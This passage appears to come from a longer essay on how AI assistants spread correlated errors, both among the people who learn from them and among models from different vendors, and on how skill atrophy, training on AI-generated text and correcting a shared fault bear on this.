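*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such trainees make mistakes on the same scans. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 medical trainees attended a workshop on ten lung scans and then diagnosed 30 more. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an AI's markings and cancer-risk estimates during the workshop, the diagnoses, both or neither. The AI diagnosed 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers then formed every possible committee of three within each group and took each committee's majority answer.

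| When trainees had the AI | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of the majority | Expected if errors were independent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

The first two rows serve as a removal test. Working without the AI, trainees who had learned with it were more accurate than the other trainees, and so were their committees. But their committees fell 1.3 points further short of the accuracy that independent errors would have allowed. This gap is weak evidence that trainees learned the AI's errors, because the shortfall counts every shared mistake, whether or not the AI had made it. The researchers' significance test also drew committees repeatedly from the same 84 people per group, so the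 gap might not appear with a different 84 people.

When trainees had the AI only during the diagnoses, they also rejected about two-thirds of its wrong classifications. They were therefore much less inclined to adopt its errors than an adherence figure from an easier task might suggest. In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, using the AI for the first 15 scans improved unaided accuracy on the next 15 and reduced common errors. But the measure of common errors used by He and colleagues falls automatically when people make fewer mistakes.

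### Whether several suppliers help

Language models often make the same mistakes, so an employer that buys assistants from several companies may still find that they fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87% among models that failed. Some of this agreement is probably because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, and that option could mislead people too.

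Asking many models therefore adds little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39:

effective number of models = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli counted any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error, so on ambiguous sentences the models may have shared a different reading. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

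An average correlation can also hide the worst failures, in which every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models implied that this would happen on only about 2%. Voting cannot correct these failures, because none of the models gave the right answer. A few of the 17 may not be real errors, since a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

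Choosing models from different companies lowers the correlation, but accuracy matters more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates on false claims. In one of their tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If both judges err 10% of the time, choosing judges from different families lowers the rate of shared errors only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates for judges from the same family would lower it from 4.2% to 2.0%, if their correlation stayed at 0.36.

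Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies with more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models make fewer errors, the remaining ones may therefore overlap more across companies.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring at 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the 20% may have been poor fits for the job whom accurate firms would also have rejected. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has a poor chance of finding a firm that judges them differently.

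Spiro found that AI models share forecasting errors, but found no evidence that human forecasters had absorbed them. The errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Spiro also examined people's forecasts on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. Their forecasts moved towards the models', but no more than would be expected from people learning more about the right answer.

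That is weak reassurance. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The later forecasts came from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch and before the three models Spiro tested existed. These forecasters were also skilled and had better records than the models, so they had little reason to defer to AI. Before ChatGPT, they already tended to misjudge the same topics as the models, perhaps because the models learned human biases from their training text.

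### Learning with several assistants

Giving each learner several assistants might help even if the assistants make some of the same errors, because they can play different roles. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics and writing.

In the mathematics experiment, 315 people solved two problems and then two similar ones without AI. Between the two stages, some had a lesson with a tutor that gave hints, and some discussed the problems with two AI classmates. One classmate often miscalculated and the other often misunderstood the concept, and learners knew about these weaknesses. The tutor and both classmates ran on GPT-5.2.

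On the unaided problems, people who had worked alone got 42% right, compared with 48% for those who had a lesson with the classmates, 59% with the tutor, and 65% with the tutor and classmates together. The combination's advantage over the tutor alone could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract highlights the combination as the strongest. The classmates' mistakes did no visible harm when learners expected them, but people using a workplace assistant get no such warning about which answers are likely to be wrong.

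In the writing experiment, 247 people wrote two essays alone, with one assistant, or with both Claude and ChatGPT in different roles. Both kinds of help improved the essays. Ideas were more alike among people with one assistant (average similarity 0.748) than among people writing alone (0.735). Among people with two assistants, similarity was 0.737, close to the unassisted level. The difference between using one assistant and using two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

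No group had one model in two roles, so the experiment can't show whether the second model or the division of roles made the difference. More of the people with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused. In each experiment, checks for inattention and automated responses excluded over 40% of recruits. The essay writers had their assistants until the end.

### When the experts retire

A senior who trained before the assistant arrived is valuable partly because they make different errors. Suppose two juniors share an error that affects 10% of samples, while a senior independently misjudges another 10%. All three are wrong about only 1% of samples. If a third junior with the shared error replaces the senior, all three are wrong about 10%. Even with the senior there, a majority vote would not correct the juniors' shared error, because they would outvote the senior, so the team has to recheck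 the samples they disagree on.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, models how a firm could run out of such seniors. In the model, juniors do tasks that written knowledge covers, and seniors do those that need unwritten judgement. AI gradually takes over more of the seniors' work as its vendor learns from many firms, and managers choose how much AI to use by looking about three years ahead. The central assumption is that people become experts only through unaided practice:

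yearly change in skill = 0.2 × [(1 − u) − S]

Here S is a worker's skill, where 1 is full expertise, and u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1. By 2035, juniors in the main scenario use AI at an intensity of 0.57, so their skill drifts towards 0.43. Becoming a senior requires a skill of 0.9. If these numbers were applied literally, no junior would qualify, but the model still produces some new seniors because it ties their number to the total amount of unaided practice.

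The supply of new seniors falls to 36% of its earlier rate by 2035, and from 2032 the firm has fewer seniors than it needs. The shortage is slow to affect the firm's output. In 2035 the firm leaves only 1.5% of its work undone, and its wage bill is 21% lower. By 2050 it leaves 9% undone. If new rules or products in 2040 mean that a quarter of the work needs human judgement again, the undone share reaches 16% by 2052.

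Catrinescu stresses that as AI covers more tasks, less work is left on which people can become experts. In the main scenario, however, juniors' own use of AI causes nearly all of the fall in the supply of new seniors. If they used none, the supply would stand at 98% of its earlier rate. Giving juniors a fifth of the hard work to do unaided would raise the supply from 36% to 59% of that rate, but the firm would lose about 4% of its output each year because they would do that work less well.

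These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how fast vendors absorb expert judgement, and in the alternative scenarios the share left undone in 2050 ranges from 1.5% to 26%. The learning equation is also too strict, since trainees learned from AI-labelled scans in He and colleagues' experiment and from an AI tutor in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. But neither experiment followed people for the years it takes to become an expert.

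### When AI-shaped work trains the next model

Today's assistants learned largely from what people wrote. If workers send an assistant's suggestions unchanged and the firm trains the next version on those messages, that version learns the old errors as if they were human choices. In the face experiment, a network exaggerated a slight bias in its training labels, but repeating an assistant's errors this way can do damage even if the next version doesn't exaggerate them.

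One danger is the loss of rare knowledge. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a series of simple word-prediction models, each on text generated by the one before. Any finite sample of text leaves out some rare words, and the next model can't learn a word it never sees. After 12 rounds, about a fifth of the rare words remained, compared with about three-quarters when human text made up 30% of each round's training data.

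Copying can also preserve facts that are no longer true. Le invented 2,000 people and the cities they lived in, then trained a small language model in rounds, each time on 30% current text and 70% text from its predecessor. If nobody moved, the model that carried its learning forward between rounds named the right city for 65% of people. If 40% moved between rounds, it named the right city for 28% and an outdated one for another 21%. Similarly, if a firm changes its refund policy, an assistant trained on old replies could keep giving customers the old policy.

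Somebody therefore has to keep finding things out at first hand, yet an assistant makes it tempting to leave that to others. In Le's theoretical model, finding out costs a share c of the value of a right answer, and asking the AI costs nothing. People rely on the AI more and more until it is no better than finding out:

accuracy of the AI = 1 − c

If the effort of working out an answer uses up 30% of what a right answer is worth, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%, and people are no better off than they were without it. If checking the AI's answer uses up 5%, and people work out the answer themselves only when the AI is wrong, its accuracy settles at 93%. Le has not tested this part on real users.

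The decline can be avoided. In Le's word experiment, keeping all the earlier training text prevented any loss of rare words. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) explains that in a related economic model, knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional standards, curiosity or duties at work can keep them learning. For example, a laboratory might require staff to confirm a random sample of diagnoses without the assistant, then use those diagnoses to train the assistant's next version.

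### Correcting the assistant and its former learners

A great advantage of a shared source of error is that a firm can correct it for everyone at once. If the vendor discovers that the laboratory's assistant mislabels nearly balanced samples, it can release an update that stops the wrong labels for every trainee on the same day. With fifty human mentors, someone might have to find and correct a different blind spot in each.

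A shared fault can also be easier to find. Suppose an assistant has a fault that affects 2% of samples. In 10,000 pooled records, the same mistake appears about 200 times, always on the same kind of sample. Now suppose fifty mentors supervise 200 samples each, and each mentor has a different blind spot that is just as common. Each passes on about four mistakes, which look like bad luck. If every blind spot is as serious as the assistant's fault, the total number of wrong results is the same, and the firm is better off with the shared fault if it finds that one sooner than it would have found the fifty.

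But the pooled records reveal the fault only if they include the correct answer from an independent source, such as a later biopsy. Comparing colleagues will not expose a mistake they all make, and a second AI may make it too. A shared assistant is therefore much easier to justify where outcomes arrive quickly and someone checks them than where nobody learns how a case turned out.

The update also leaves the trainees' false rule in place. Catrinescu describes three ways a junior can discover that a tool was wrong: a senior catches the mistake, its consequences become visible, or the junior does the task unaided and compares the results. Consequences may take years to appear, and the comparison works only if the junior has not already adopted the tool's error. In the tissue experiments, people who had adopted it kept making the same error when they worked alone without feedback.

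People might learn the right rule from the corrected assistant's labels, the same way they learned the wrong one. No published experiment appears to have tested this, and people who are now confident in the old rule may resist. The firm could retrain people more directly by using its logs to find who saw the wrong labels, which it could not do for a mentor's trainees. It could tell the people affected which samples the assistant had mislabelled and in which direction, then have them classify similar samples unaided, with the right answer and an explanation after each one. People in the nutrition experiments learned most from this kind of feedback, although they had no false rule to unlearn.

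The retraining should include samples that the assistant never labelled, because the bias people learned in the tissue task spread to evenly balanced samples. Testing people without the assistant some weeks later would show whether the correction lasted.
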